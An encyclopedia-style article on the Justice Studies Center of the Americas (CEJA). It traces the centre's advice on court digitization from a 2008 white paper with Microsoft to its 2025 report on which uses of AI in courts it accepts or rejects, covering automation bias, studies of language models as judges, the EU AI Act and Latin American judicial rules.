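# The Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA) and artificial intelligence in the courts

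## What CEJA is, and its work on court digitization before 2025

The Justice Studies Center of the Americas (CEJA, from its Spanish name, Centro de Estudios de Justicia de las Américas) is an intergovernmental body in Santiago, Chile, that studies how courts and prosecution services work and helps governments reform them. Its English documents often use the initials JSCA. The Organization of American States (OAS), which brings together the states of the Western Hemisphere, created it in 1999. CEJA conducts comparative research, provides specialized training and technical assistance, and organizes exchanges of experience between countries. It has advised courts on computing since the 2000s, including what to buy and what to fix before buying anything, and in 2025 it published a report on artificial intelligence (AI) in the judiciary.

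### Mandate, board and money

The heads of state and government of the Americas agreed to set up the centre at their second summit, in Santiago in April 1998. On 15 November 1999 the OAS General Assembly passed resolution AG/RES. 1 (XXVI-E/99), which contains the founding statute. Under JSCA's statute (1999), the centre has three objectives: to facilitate the training of justice personnel, the exchange of information and technical cooperation, and support for reform and modernization. None of its listed functions lets CEJA issue binding rules, inspect a court or penalize a state, so a supreme court can ignore its advice.

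All OAS member states are members of CEJA. The General Assembly elects a board of seven from the states' nominees, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. With the approval of the region's ministers of justice, the board appoints an executive director for a four-year term, renewable once. The ministers also set CEJA's policy guidelines at their periodic meetings, known as REMJA. CEJA therefore has technical autonomy in its daily work, but the governments it advises influence its direction.

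Chile won the bid to host CEJA in January 2000 over four other bids, according to JSCA's *Resolutions Year 2000*. The board made that decision at its first meeting, where it also urged that ministers be reminded of their financial commitments. Under Article 17 of its statute, CEJA depends on voluntary contributions from member states and whatever it can raise from other public and private sources. The region's leaders promised a funding plan in 2001, according to JSCA's outline of its place in the inter-American system, but funding remained a problem. JSCA's *2023 Annual Report* lists Chile as the only state that pays an annual fee. That year, management wrote to foreign ministries about their quotas, proposed projects to American, Canadian and German aid agencies, tried a campaign for public donations and kept to an austerity policy. A body funded this way will do much of its work on subjects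 that donors want to fund, so a new subject on its agenda may reflect a donor's interest.

On 28 June 2024 the OAS General Assembly recognized CEJA's value for democracy and the rule of law in resolution AG/RES. 3029, a part of *Strengthening Democracy* (2024) that marks the centre's twenty-fifth anniversary. The member states credited CEJA with technical expertise in promoting and monitoring justice reforms, and invited other OAS bodies, including the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, to work with it. They told its executive director to draw up a roadmap for more visibility, closer collaboration and "institutional sustainability". The resolution commits no money and does not mention technology. The reforms that the member states credited CEJA with promoting concern oral proceedings, transparency, promptness and equality.

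### The written case file, and what a computer can do with it

Most of CEJA's advice on technology concerns the written case file (*expediente*). *Perspectivas de uso e impactos de las TIC*, a white paper by CEJA and Microsoft on information and communications technology in Latin American justice, describes how the file works. The parties' submissions, the replies of outside bodies and the court's own orders all go into one paper dossier, under detailed formal rules. The judge then decides from the dossier alone, generally without direct contact with the parties. Clerks assemble the file, which in practice gives them control of the case and creates an opportunity for corruption. The case may have to wait while the parties consult the file, and it may stop altogether if somebody loses it.

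A court can use computers to handle such a file in three ways. Digitization turns the paper into data, as when a clerk scans a claim or a lawyer submits it electronically, and the same steps follow in the same order. With automation, a program carries out a step by following rules that a person wrote beforehand. It might assign a new claim to a judge, warn the office that a deadline is near, or apply one standard order to several hundred unopposed debt claims. The AI systems now in use can summarize the file or draft a ruling, and they produce this output from patterns extracted from large amounts of data. Someone has to check each sentence of an AI summary against the file, because there is no written rule behind the sentence that could show whether it is right.

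### The white paper with Microsoft

Cristián Hernández of CEJA and Roberto Adelardi of Microsoft drafted the white paper, and a workshop was held to discuss its contents. The paper is undated but was very probably written in the first half of 2008. It cites survey data from 2007, forecasts the caseload of Chile's family courts for 2008, and mentions a Mexican constitutional amendment on criminal procedure that the Senate had passed but the states had not yet ratified. Mexico completed that reform in June 2008.

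In 2007, only 30% of Latin Americans told pollsters that they had some or much confidence in the judiciary, compared with 39% for the government. CEJA and Microsoft attribute the slowness and remoteness of the courts to the formalism of written case files and the way courts organize themselves. Judges run their offices without management training, and many assume that their independence in deciding cases extends to organizing staff. Different courts may each send their own official to serve notices in the same neighbourhood.

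Most countries of the region had by then introduced oral criminal trials, but many still handled the pretrial stage in writing, and most cases never got past that stage. The white paper cites Chilean figures for the first half of 2007, when prosecutors brought formal charges, or took an equivalent step, in 24.3% of the cases they received, and 2.3% of those went to oral trial. Some courts had put case tracking online but still organized their work around the written file. The public could see where a case stood, but cases took as long as before.

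This leads to the paper's main principle, that technology should support a reform and never be its purpose. A court should first ask which practice it wants to change and why, and only then ask what technology could contribute, compare the alternatives, adapt one, put it into service and monitor the results. A court that skips the first question "mechanizes inefficiency", as the paper puts it. Its drafters had seen computers used as typewriters. The argument is plausible, and much of the later advice depends on it, but the evidence is thin. There are no courts, projects or sums of money in the list of regional failures behind it. The list reads as the shared experience of people who had watched such projects go wrong, and should be weighed as such.

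CEJA and Microsoft put case-tracking systems first among the purchases they recommend, because statistics, management control and public information all use their data. They distinguish systems for written files, for oral hearings (which must store audio or video) and for simple, high-volume cases, and they call it an error to design all three around written files. They also describe the "paperless court", where every work process runs on linked systems, and litigation conducted entirely over the internet. They consider online litigation suitable only for disputes where it does no harm for the judge to decide alone from written arguments without ever seeing the parties, which in practice means small claims and unopposed debts.

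The paper reports that in the special courts of one federal region of Brazil, average case time fell from 789 days to 38 after the introduction of an online system called e-proc. The courts had simplified their procedure at the same time, and the figure does not separate the two effects. If anything, it supports the paper's argument that software is effective when a court also changes how it works.

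On investment the advice is practical:

- Budget for upkeep. A case-tracking system may cost a few million dollars, and its yearly maintenance about 15% of the initial development.
- Expect to pay database specialists far more than courts usually pay administrative staff.
- Schedule the whole roll-out from the start. Several pilot projects in the region never spread beyond the first office because nobody had planned the next one.
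- Decide in advance which indicators will count as success.

Before any purchase, the institution's leaders should be able to answer four questions. Is the investment part of an overall strategic plan? Which work processes will it affect, and how? Does the institution have, or can it hire, people who can judge the technical choice? Have the authorities helped set the criteria, or have they left that to the technicians?

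The part on suppliers needs a more careful reading because a supplier helped write it. Microsoft sent five of the eighteen people at the workshop and CEJA sent three. Seven came from courts, their administrative and training bodies, and prosecution services, one came from the Spanish technology company Indra, and the other two were consultants. Some of the text is still critical of the industry. According to the text, courts had failed to define what they needed, and vendors had filled the gap. Courts had also paid for custom systems without securing the intellectual property, and the vendor then sold the product again elsewhere while the court stayed dependent on it. The proposed remedy is a small but competent internal team that can choose and supervise outside firms, with outsourcing only where suppliers compete and the contract sets precise service levels.

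The commercial interest is easier to suspect elsewhere in the document. It tells courts choosing between open-source and licensed software to compare the costs of purchase and maintenance, the support available after a failure, and the reliability of future development. These criteria are reasonable, but they omit the freedom to inspect the code and to change supplier, the two points on which open-source software has the clearest advantage. The document also says that courts pose no special problem of data security and can adopt the standards of other industries, a convenient conclusion for a company that sells general products. That conclusion may still have been right for storing files in 2008, but it is harder to apply to a system that processes the content of a case.

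The paper's advice on case tracking, training, online litigation and investment does not include AI. A few of its examples come close to what would now be called decision support, in which a tool informs an official who still makes the decision. Since 1989, an application in Argentina's federal justice system had helped civil judges calculate damages by retrieving earlier awards in similar cases, and the paper credits it with more predictable awards and lower insurance premiums. The paper also calls for software that would let prosecutors quickly sort cases by their characteristics and search for patterns across them.

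The use of AI in court was already being discussed by 2006. e-justicia's *La justicia en la sociedad del conocimiento* (2006), a comparative study of Ibero-American courts, includes a chart of AI applications and an example of decision-support systems from New Zealand. A team at the Open University of Catalonia wrote the study for the Ibero-American Judicial Summit, a forum of the region's judiciaries, and CEJA's online library holds a copy.

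### Measuring what courts publish

CEJA's next large contribution focused on citizens rather than the court's internal work. On 29 September 2011 it held a seminar on electronic justice in Santiago with the administrative corporation of the Chilean judiciary. Papers from the seminar fill much of issue 16 of *Sistemas Judiciales*, a journal that CEJA publishes with INECIP, an Argentine research institute. The editors state that the views in the journal's *El rol de las Nuevas Tecnologías en el Sistema de Justicia* are those of the individual authors, and most of these authors came from outside CEJA. Dory Reiling, for instance, argued that the right technology for civil justice depends on the court's task, so a court that gives a creditor an enforceable title needs different tools from one that judges a contested claim.

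The article from CEJA is by Ricardo Lillo, then its coordinator for management and information. In a complaint similar to the white paper's, Lillo wrote that Latin America had changed its laws intensively but its practices much less, and that citizens had hardly noticed an improvement. Lillo saw the internet as a way to open up institutions that had long been distant from citizens, and presented two indexes meant to push them to become more open.

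The older one, the Index of Accessibility of Judicial Information on the Internet (Índice de Accesibilidad a la Información Judicial en Internet), was by then in its seventh edition. CEJA's researchers examined the websites of the judiciary and the public prosecution service in each of the 34 active OAS member states, which makes up to 68 institutions. They checked for ten categories of information:

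| Category | Applies to |
|---|---|
| An institutional website with basic features | Both |
| Judgments, sorted by subject, jurisdiction and level of court | Judiciaries only |
| Internal agreements, instructions and regulations | Both |
| Statistics on cases received, resolved and pending | Both |
| Schedule of hearings | Judiciaries only |
| Physical and material resources | Both |
| Budgets | Both |
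| Salaries, assets, careers and disciplinary matters of officials | Both |
| Job competitions and tenders | Both |
| Free and universal access to the site | Both |

CEJA then ranked the institutions, reasoning that a public ranking would embarrass those that lagged behind and that the list of categories would guide web teams. The second index, new at the time, applied the same approach to online services.

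A high score shows that a court publishes its statistics and keeps them current, but doesn't measure whether they are correct. The white paper had reported outdated, missing and even falsified entries in the region's court databases. None of the twelve countries in an Ibero-American judicial statistics project that CEJA coordinated could state how long its finished cases had taken across all courts and subjects. Such weak records limit what any later system, including AI, can reliably draw from them.

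### The pandemic and after

From March 2020, the COVID-19 lockdowns forced courts to make changes within weeks, including some that CEJA had recommended for years and others it had not. In an issue of Sistemas Judiciales on technology and justice, practitioners from Argentina, Mexico, Colombia, Costa Rica and Chile describe that year's experience with digital files and signatures, linked information systems, the presentation of digital evidence, and preliminary hearings and trials by video. Other contributors discuss the dangers, including those of holding criminal jury trials remotely.

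In their editorial, Gonzalo Rua and Leonel González Postigo describe two ways of thinking about court technology. The first, which they call technocratic, is to pursue efficiency even to the point of proposing that machines make some judicial decisions automatically, on the theory that an algorithm could project what a judge would decide at trial. The second is to accept technology where it strengthens public oral hearings, for example in the offices that schedule them. Rua and González Postigo plainly favor the second, but they name nobody who holds the first view, so it is hard to tell how much support it had.

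AI now appears by name, as a new and interesting debate. The editors concede that they and their colleagues had not yet built the tools to judge how it fits the rules of the reformed justice systems. The 2008 principle that technology should serve the reform thus still held, but the reform now meant specifically a human judge who hears the parties in public.

CEJA took up remote hearings again in February 2023, with a regional discussion of their benefits and limits for court users. The same year it drew up a roadmap for digital case folders in the anti-corruption unit of Paraguay's prosecution service. In November 2023 judges and officials from the region's supreme courts and judicial academies attended a UNESCO training on AI and the rule of law at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Executive director Nataly Ponce represented CEJA, which then opened talks with UNESCO about joint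 work on AI in justice systems. CEJA's *Plan de Trabajo 2025* included a project dedicated to this subject for Peru's judiciary, in partnership with the US State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement.

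## The 2025 report: which uses of AI in court CEJA accepts and which it rejects

Some months before its report on AI, CEJA measured how far the region's courts had fallen behind with their work. CEJA's *I Index of Judicial Congestion in the Americas* (2025) covers 13 Latin American judiciaries from 2018 to 2024. The researchers looked for figures in 22 countries, but the other nine had none that were recent and comparable enough to use. The main measure is the congestion rate:

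congestion rate = (cases filed during the year + cases pending at its start) ÷ cases resolved during the year

If a court starts the year with 500 cases, receives 500 more and finishes 500, its congestion rate is 2. CEJA classes a rate of 1 as no congestion, above 1 and up to 1.5 as acceptable, 1.5 to 2 as a risk, and more than 2 as critical. In 2024 Panama had a rate of 1.39, Costa Rica 1.41, Colombia 2.04 and Chile 2.55, so Chilean courts finished about 39 of every 100 cases before them. Brazil's latest figure, for 2023, was 3.56, and Uruguay's, for 2022, was 10.22.

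CEJA reports that the regional average fell from 2.81 in 2022 to 1.98 in 2024, but most of this fall comes from a change in the sample. The average gives every country equal weight, and Uruguay and Brazil count toward the 2022 figure but not the 2024 one. For the seven countries with data in both years, the average fell from 2.02 to 1.98.

The index attributes court delays more to how courts organize their work than to a lack of money, since budgets rose for two decades without a matching gain in speed. Its recommended remedies include using AI to prioritize cases and for "predictive analysis and informed decision-making", with guarantees of transparency and judicial control. The report on AI is more cautious, describing congestion as both a reason for courts to adopt AI and a danger, because overloaded courts may accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

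### Three classes of use

CEJA published the report in Spanish in late 2025 as *Inteligencia Artificial en los Poderes Judiciales* (2025), and in English the following year as *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026). The report separates the running of a court from adjudication, which is the judge's work of establishing facts, applying the law and deciding a case. Within adjudication, it distinguishes tools that support a decision from tools that take it over.

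Administrative uses of AI include scheduling hearings, transcribing them and removing names from rulings. Pizarro Zúñiga strongly recommends these uses, arguing that they pose little risk to rights and free staff for harder work. They also fit a policy CEJA has long promoted, in which professional managers run the court office and judges only decide cases. The gain in efficiency is less certain than the English edition suggests. That edition omits a note in the Spanish edition about research by Münch and Ferraz (2024), which questions the productivity gains from certain uses of AI at Brazil's National Council of Justice. Some administrative tools can also affect the outcome of a case. The report's examples include software that allocates cases by their expected complexity and the staff available, whereas many legal systems allocate them at random so that nobody can choose the judge.

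Decision support includes summaries of the case file and predictions of the outcome. Pizarro Zúñiga accepts it with caution and asks for transparency, accountability and close evaluation of each tool.

CEJA opposes substitution, in which AI takes over a decision or the reasoning behind it. This covers machines that judge alone and also AI text that interprets a statute, assesses evidence or proposes a ruling, but not help with spelling, style or plain language. Peru's courts use a tool called Amauta Pro to draft rulings on protective measures in cases of violence. If the drafts contain the legal reasoning, this use would seem to count as substitution, even where a judge reads and signs them. Courts in the region disagree about such drafting, and Colombia's rules forbid uses that were tested and approved in an Argentine pilot.

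It is unclear how often AI already replaces judges' decisions. Pizarro Zúñiga writes that several judiciaries allow this in repetitive or simple cases, interim rulings and rulings on admissibility (whether the court will hear a claim at all), but the supporting note names no court that does so. It cites a 2023 count by the Ibero-American Judicial Summit that found 97 AI tools: 57 in Brazil, 23 in Spain and 17 in seven other places. The note's examples from that count are mostly clerical or advisory, such as sorting complaints, answering citizens' questions and estimating the chance of a settlement.

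### How a summary selects the facts

A case may include contracts, expert reports and transcripts that take weeks to read, and a program can summarize them in seconds. But summarizing is more than clerical work, because the program has to leave things out, and which passages matter depends on the case.

Suppose a medical report records an injury, the patient's account of how it happened, and an earlier illness. The patient's account may matter most in an assault trial, while the illness may matter most in a compensation claim because it could reduce the damages. If software leaves the illness out of its summary, the omission helps the claimant, and a judge who reads only the summary will decide the claim on the facts the software selected without noticing that one is missing.

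Court staff already make selections of this kind. In the written systems that CEJA and Microsoft described, clerks assembled the file from which the judge decided, and Pizarro Zúñiga concedes that clerks and assistants often deal with admissibility in practice. The fair comparison is therefore between the software and a busy clerk, and CEJA has no evidence on which omits more. However, a flaw in a shared program can affect every court that uses it, not just one court as a clerk's habits do.

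### The arguments against AI in adjudication

If courts have treated one group more harshly, a model trained on their past rulings can repeat that pattern and even amplify it. But Pizarro Zúñiga also cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) as evidence that algorithms can reduce discrimination. These claims can both be true because an institution can measure a program's bias by running it on thousands of past cases, which is much harder to do with a judge. Someone still has to run the test and act on the result.

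Human review is the usual safeguard, but CEJA doubts that it works under a heavy caseload. A judge with too many files will check the machine's output quickly or not at all, and sign as a formality. This tendency to accept a machine's output without proper checking is called automation bias. The evidence is mixed. Kolkman and colleagues (2024), whom CEJA cites in the Spanish edition, spent nine months helping to develop a system for appeals against Dutch traffic fines. They found little agreement between the decisions of legal assistants who used the system and those of assistants who did not. The system was also worse than the assistants at predicting what the judge would decide.

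By contrast, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American, and found that the scores had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing. Judges often overrode them. But a summary is harder to ignore than a score, because a judge can set a score aside and decide from the file, while a summary is meant to spare the judge from reading the file.

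Pizarro Zúñiga also warns that case law could stagnate. Today's models are trained mostly on rulings that people wrote, and they need recent ones to reflect new laws and social change. If courts handed their decisions to AI, the recent rulings would be machine-written, so each new model would learn from the output of the last one and old criteria would become entrenched. A court could interrupt this loop by labelling machine-written rulings and leaving them out of the training data. It could also give the model a new statute along with the case, without retraining it, but neither step would make up for a shortage of new human rulings.

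The argument about minorities is that models tend toward the statistically most probable result, which Pizarro Zúñiga calls "majority bias", while one task of the courts is to protect people whom the majority might not. There is good evidence that models converge. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that different families of models disagree with each other much less than people do on legal tasks, even when the settings and the wording of the question vary. But they do not simply converge on the average human view. In data from Choi that the article reanalyzes, the answers of three leading models were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, about as far as the typical person's, which were 21 to 23 points away. A court system that relied on one model would therefore lose much of the variety among its judges, and with it the chance that an unusual claim reaches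 a receptive judge. These figures do not measure whether minorities would fare worse.

The remaining argument is that procedural law gives certain decisions to the judge, including whether to admit a claim, because access to justice depends on them. Only the legislature can take that power away, after an open debate. The Spanish edition calls substitution incompatible with the democratic rule of law "en ausencia de leyes habilitantes" (in the absence of laws that permit it). The English edition omits this condition and seems to reject substitution in all circumstances, although it keeps the passage about legislative debate. The Spanish version is more coherent, since an objection based on existing statutes no longer applies once the legislature changes them. Such a law would still have to respect the right to a fair hearing in the American Convention on Human Rights, which a note in the Spanish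 edition also cites.

### Prediction, and experiments with AI judges

Some scholars expect much more from AI than CEJA does. The report cites Alarie (2016), who thinks AI could eliminate the law's grey areas, and Alarie and colleagues (2018), who expect its predictions to be faster, more objective and more precise than human analysis. The best evidence for this view is a study by Cohen and colleagues (2023), described in a note to the Spanish edition. They collected rulings from Canada and California on whether a worker was an employee or an independent contractor, identified the relevant facts in each case, and trained models that predicted the result with more than 90% accuracy.

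That result is impressive, but the researchers took the facts from finished rulings, so the models never had to decide which witness to believe. Cohen and colleagues recommend such tools only as support, because in the cases the models got wrong, the judge's attention to a specific detail had been essential. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four leading language models to predict the decision in every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures overstated how well they did.

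Deciding a case is a different task from predicting its outcome. Pizarro Zúñiga writes that current AI cannot critically assess whether facts are true, reason about norms, show empathy or innovate. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested part of this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had taken earlier. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran could not get the model to behave more like a human judge by changing its prompts.

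Whether the judges or the model did better depends on what judges are supposed to do. Posner and Saran call judges' willingness to depart from rules a strength, because following a rule sometimes produces a bad outcome. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton highlighted this passage in a 2025 column. Other human departures are harder to defend. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the order of the evidence can influence even professional judges in criminal cases.

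In a further experiment, judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner described the experiment in an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

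Models did much worse when they had to write a full judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several of them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. With access to a collection of legal texts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy on the knowledge test, but its written ruling scored 37 out of 100, the highest mark of any model. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72% and the accuracy of legal reasoning was below 40%. The judges who assessed GPT-4.1's ruling said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is the kind of text a hurried reviewer would approve.

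Much stronger models have succeeded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the poor Polish marks are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The successes are harder for CEJA to dismiss, because applying legal rules more consistently than federal judges is hard to distinguish from reasoning about norms. The claim about facts remains largely untested, because a written appeal doesn't require anyone to judge whether a witness is telling the truth.

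### What better models would not change

More capable models would weaken several of CEJA's objections because they would make fewer errors and leave less out of summaries. A court can also measure how uncertain a model is, as *Generative Gap Filling* points out, and send the doubtful cases to a person. Automation bias might well get worse, since a judge who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. The legal argument would still hold, because a statute that gives a decision to the judge applies even if someone else could make it better.

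Public confidence may not depend on accuracy. In February 2026 a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had described using AI as an aid in an election-law case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and was also concerned about the impression that judges outsource their work, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). But in a random-sample survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% had used AI for legal research.

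Posner adds in the lecture that a model can write a plausible legal argument for its ruling, but it is not clear that the argument led to the result, and a party who appeals needs to know what to attack. Posner also describes a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them, but a human judge belongs to an institution that can question, overrule or discipline that person. Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" in a case that could go either way.

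CEJA's practical advice is inconsistent with its own objections. The second chapter of the report lists applications that a court might match to its needs. Under judicial support, the list includes "automated judicial decision-making systems", the prediction of case outcomes and the assessment of a person's risk of reoffending, with no warning next to any of them. The list is probably an inventory of what Pizarro Zúñiga found in other documents, and later in the chapter CEJA tells courts to classify uses by risk. But an official who reads only the list will see automated decisions offered alongside search engines for case law.

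### The EU AI Act and courts

The report takes its approach to risk from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on those it calls high-risk and places few obligations on most others. The high-risk list includes systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act's preamble excludes purely supporting administrative tasks, such as removing names from rulings, from the high-risk category. It also states that a human must make the final decision, but the Act's list of banned practices does not mention AI judges.

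Pizarro Zúñiga describes the main division correctly but is imprecise about the details. The English edition says that the Act classifies court administration as low-risk, but the Act only leaves such work out of the high-risk class. The Spanish edition more carefully attributes the low-risk label to judicial rules that follow the European model. Pizarro Zúñiga also treats the evaluation of evidence, criminal profiling and the prediction of reoffending as high-risk support for judges. The Act deals with these mainly as police uses, and it bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

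More important for CEJA's argument, Article 6 of the Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The supplier of a summarizing tool could argue that the tool only prepares the judge's work. The strict duties for high-risk systems might then not apply to summarizing tools, which are CEJA's example of how software can shape a decision.

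Those duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to courts from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. They will now apply to uses on the high-risk list, including those in courts, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Colombia and Brazil have already adopted judicial rules on the European model, so their courts will have to work out how to apply it before they can draw on the experience of European courts.

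## The procedure CEJA recommends to a court that wants to adopt AI

The second chapter of CEJA's 2025 report sets out a procedure for courts that are considering AI. Pizarro Zúñiga links its steps through a "theory of change", a planning method from policy evaluation. Planners write down the problem they want to solve, the resources and activities they will devote to it, what these should produce, and the final improvement they expect. Each link between these is a testable assumption.

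Suppose a family court buys software that summarizes case files because families wait too long for a ruling. The court is assuming that staff will read less and use the time saved to prepare hearings, and that slow preparation causes the wait. If the cause is a shortage of judges, families will wait as long as before even if the software works perfectly.

### The problem, the objectives and the possible tools

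CEJA suggests that a court start with nine questions, including whether cases take too long and whether staff already use generative AI without permission. The court then looks for the causes of its problems in case data, performance indicators, interviews and focus groups. But the first question is what the court wants to change by adopting AI, which assumes that AI is the remedy. In 2008, CEJA and Microsoft had told courts to choose the practice they wanted to change before considering technology.

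Pizarro Zúñiga wants the court to judge whether AI suits the problem, but no step in the procedure requires the court to compare AI with simpler remedies. In Colombia, by contrast, Article 6 of the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) requires court staff, before using generative AI, to consider whether a safer or more reliable kind of tool could do the task.

For the second step, Pizarro Zúñiga compiled 7 general and 25 specific objectives from existing guidelines. Nine of the specific ones concern efficiency, four the judge's work, five access and transparency, and seven governance. None has a target or a deadline, so the court must add these. It must also check each objective against national law. For example, one objective is to estimate the risk that a person will reoffend. In Brazil, Article 10 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615, de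 11 de março de 2025* (2025) prohibits basing a ruling on software that predicts reoffending from someone's personality, characteristics or behaviour.

The court then picks tools that fit its objectives from a list of 39 applications in four groups: administration, judicial support, access to justice and data protection.

### Four ways to obtain a tool

A court can obtain AI under four supply models. The table combines Pizarro Zúñiga's comparison with what follows from how each model works.

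| Supply model | Cost | Control | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | Low at first, but the court needs technical staff to adapt and maintain it | The court can change the software | Files can stay on the court's servers |
| Own development | Mainly the salaries of a technical team | The court controls the design and the training data | Files can stay on the court's servers |
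| Commissioned system | Generally high, because of customization, support and updates | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| General commercial product, such as ChatGPT | A subscription, with little to adapt | The supplier decides how the model works and when it changes | Prompts normally go to the supplier's servers |

Pizarro Zúñiga prefers that courts develop their own systems, alone or with partners, because this makes it easier to correct biases and comply with the law. The main objection to commercial products is the risk to confidentiality. A clerk who pastes a sealed file into a chatbot may break data protection law or the secrecy of an investigation. The region's judiciaries have reached different conclusions about this, and their rules are more permissive than CEJA's summary suggests.

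In Colombia, according to CEJA, staff may use only generative tools that the judiciary has authorized, which rules out using commercial products directly. However, the agreement issued by the Higher Council of the Judiciary requires authorization only for using generative AI in tasks outside a list of dozens of permitted ones. For the listed tasks, staff may use the tools at their disposal. The agreement tells them to avoid the free versions of commercial chatbots, which leaves room for paid ones. But for anything beyond routine office work, staff must also avoid tools if they cannot find out what data trained them or how they work. Few suppliers of general products disclose that much, so the practical effect may be close to what CEJA describes.

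About 30% of the staff who answered the council's survey in July 2024 had used AI at work, mostly free and commercial generative tools, which gave the council reason to act. The agreement was still the main framework in March 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Colombia* (2026), and the council was drafting technical standards for approved tools. The agreement is binding but has no penalties of its own. Higher courts have dealt with some of the failures. In December 2025 the Superior Tribunal of Bogotá annulled a conviction because the judge had cited nonexistent judgments, and ordered disciplinary referrals.

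CEJA reports that Brazil accepts outside products only if suppliers adapt them to the courts' needs. This omits an important exception. Under Article 19 of Resolution 615, where a court offers no tailored tool, judges and staff may take out private subscriptions to commercial models. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts except the Supreme Federal Court, attaches conditions:

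- Users must complete training and tell their court about the use.
- The supplier may not train its models on their data.
- Confidential documents need anonymization or equivalent technical protection.
- Users may not apply these products to high-risk tasks.

Under a resolution of Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça, a judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's system must log its use. Colombia requires disclosure. The Conselho published the resolution in its gazette on 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days later, in July, and courts had until March 2026 to adapt existing projects.

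The 2025 directives of Chubut, an Argentine province, do not specify a type of AI tool or mention one that the court supplies. Pizarro Zúñiga infers that staff may use commercial chatbots, though the omission is weak evidence that they may. The protocol of Río Negro's judiciary, in another Argentine province, explicitly gives guidelines for using ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

### Readiness and principles

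The chapter puts the choice of supply model before the diagnosis of the court's data, infrastructure, staff skills, security and legal constraints. A court would do better to start the diagnosis earlier, because it can't develop its own tool without engineers and usable data. CEJA does list institutional capacity among the resources to consider, and concedes that there is no single formula.

The diagnosis also covers willingness to change. Pizarro Zúñiga cites research by Brayne and Christin (2020) on staff who resisted crime-prediction tools, partly because they saw the tools as a way to monitor their work. Their resistance reduced the quality of the data and how much people used the recommendations.

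The court then adopts principles. Pizarro Zúñiga collected 14 from national and international documents and marked which sources contain each one. The English edition's table has eleven sources: the rules of Colombia, Brazil, Spain, New Zealand, Canada, Chubut and the city of Buenos Aires, a proposed Ibero-American code of ethics, and texts from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and a UN special rapporteur. Counting the entries gives this result:

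| Principle | Sources |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination and prevention of bias | 10 |
| Human control | 9 |
| Impartiality, equality and procedural fairness | 9 |
| Primacy of fundamental rights | 8 |
| Training and informed use | 8 |
| Data protection and privacy | 8 |
| Transparency and explainability | 7 |
| Accountability | 7 |
| Information security | 7 |
| Auditability and traceability | 6 |
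| Collaborative governance | 6 |
| Due process | 4 |
| Proportionality | 3 |
| Judicial independence | 2 |

The Spanish edition lists CEJA itself as a third source for judicial independence.

The count shows that the drafters of these documents share a vocabulary, and that a court would be unusual if its rules did not mention discrimination. It does not measure importance, since drafters may leave out due process because their constitution already guarantees it. The sources also did not reach their conclusions independently. Colombia's council took definitions from UNESCO and the Council of Europe, and UNESCO gave it feedback on its guidelines.

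The table is also incomplete. Brazil has no entry for judicial independence, even though Article 10 of its resolution gives the independence of judges as a reason for banning certain systems. Guidance from the United Kingdom is among the documents consulted but is not in the table. Chubut has no entry for data protection or information security. If that is correct, the province has left out the two principles that matter most when staff use commercial chatbots, which Chubut apparently allows.

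### Who decides, and how risky a tool is

Pizarro Zúñiga wants an official document to establish who approves each project, which controls apply and who is responsible if it fails. The court could appoint a committee or a chief AI officer. Brazil has a national committee that can change the risk level a court has given its tool, or order an impact assessment. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats on the committee but no vote.

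CEJA next recommends that the court classify AI uses by risk, on the model of the EU AI Act. The court draws up a scale from prohibited to low-risk uses, with definitions and examples, and imposes stricter validation, audits and human oversight as the risk rises. CEJA leaves the scale to each court, so courts can classify the same tool differently. Brazil treats supervised summaries of documents for case management as low-risk, which exempts them from the impact assessment that the Conselho Nacional de Justiça requires for high-risk tools. Colombia places summaries of facts and testimony in the most sensitive group of permitted uses, with special duties of transparency, accountability and privacy.

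### The pilot and the impact assessment

CEJA recommends that a court run a pilot before full deployment, with clear objectives and limited to one application in one court or unit. The pilot ends with an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of the tool's likely effects on rights and on the institution. The court then adopts the tool, changes it or drops it.

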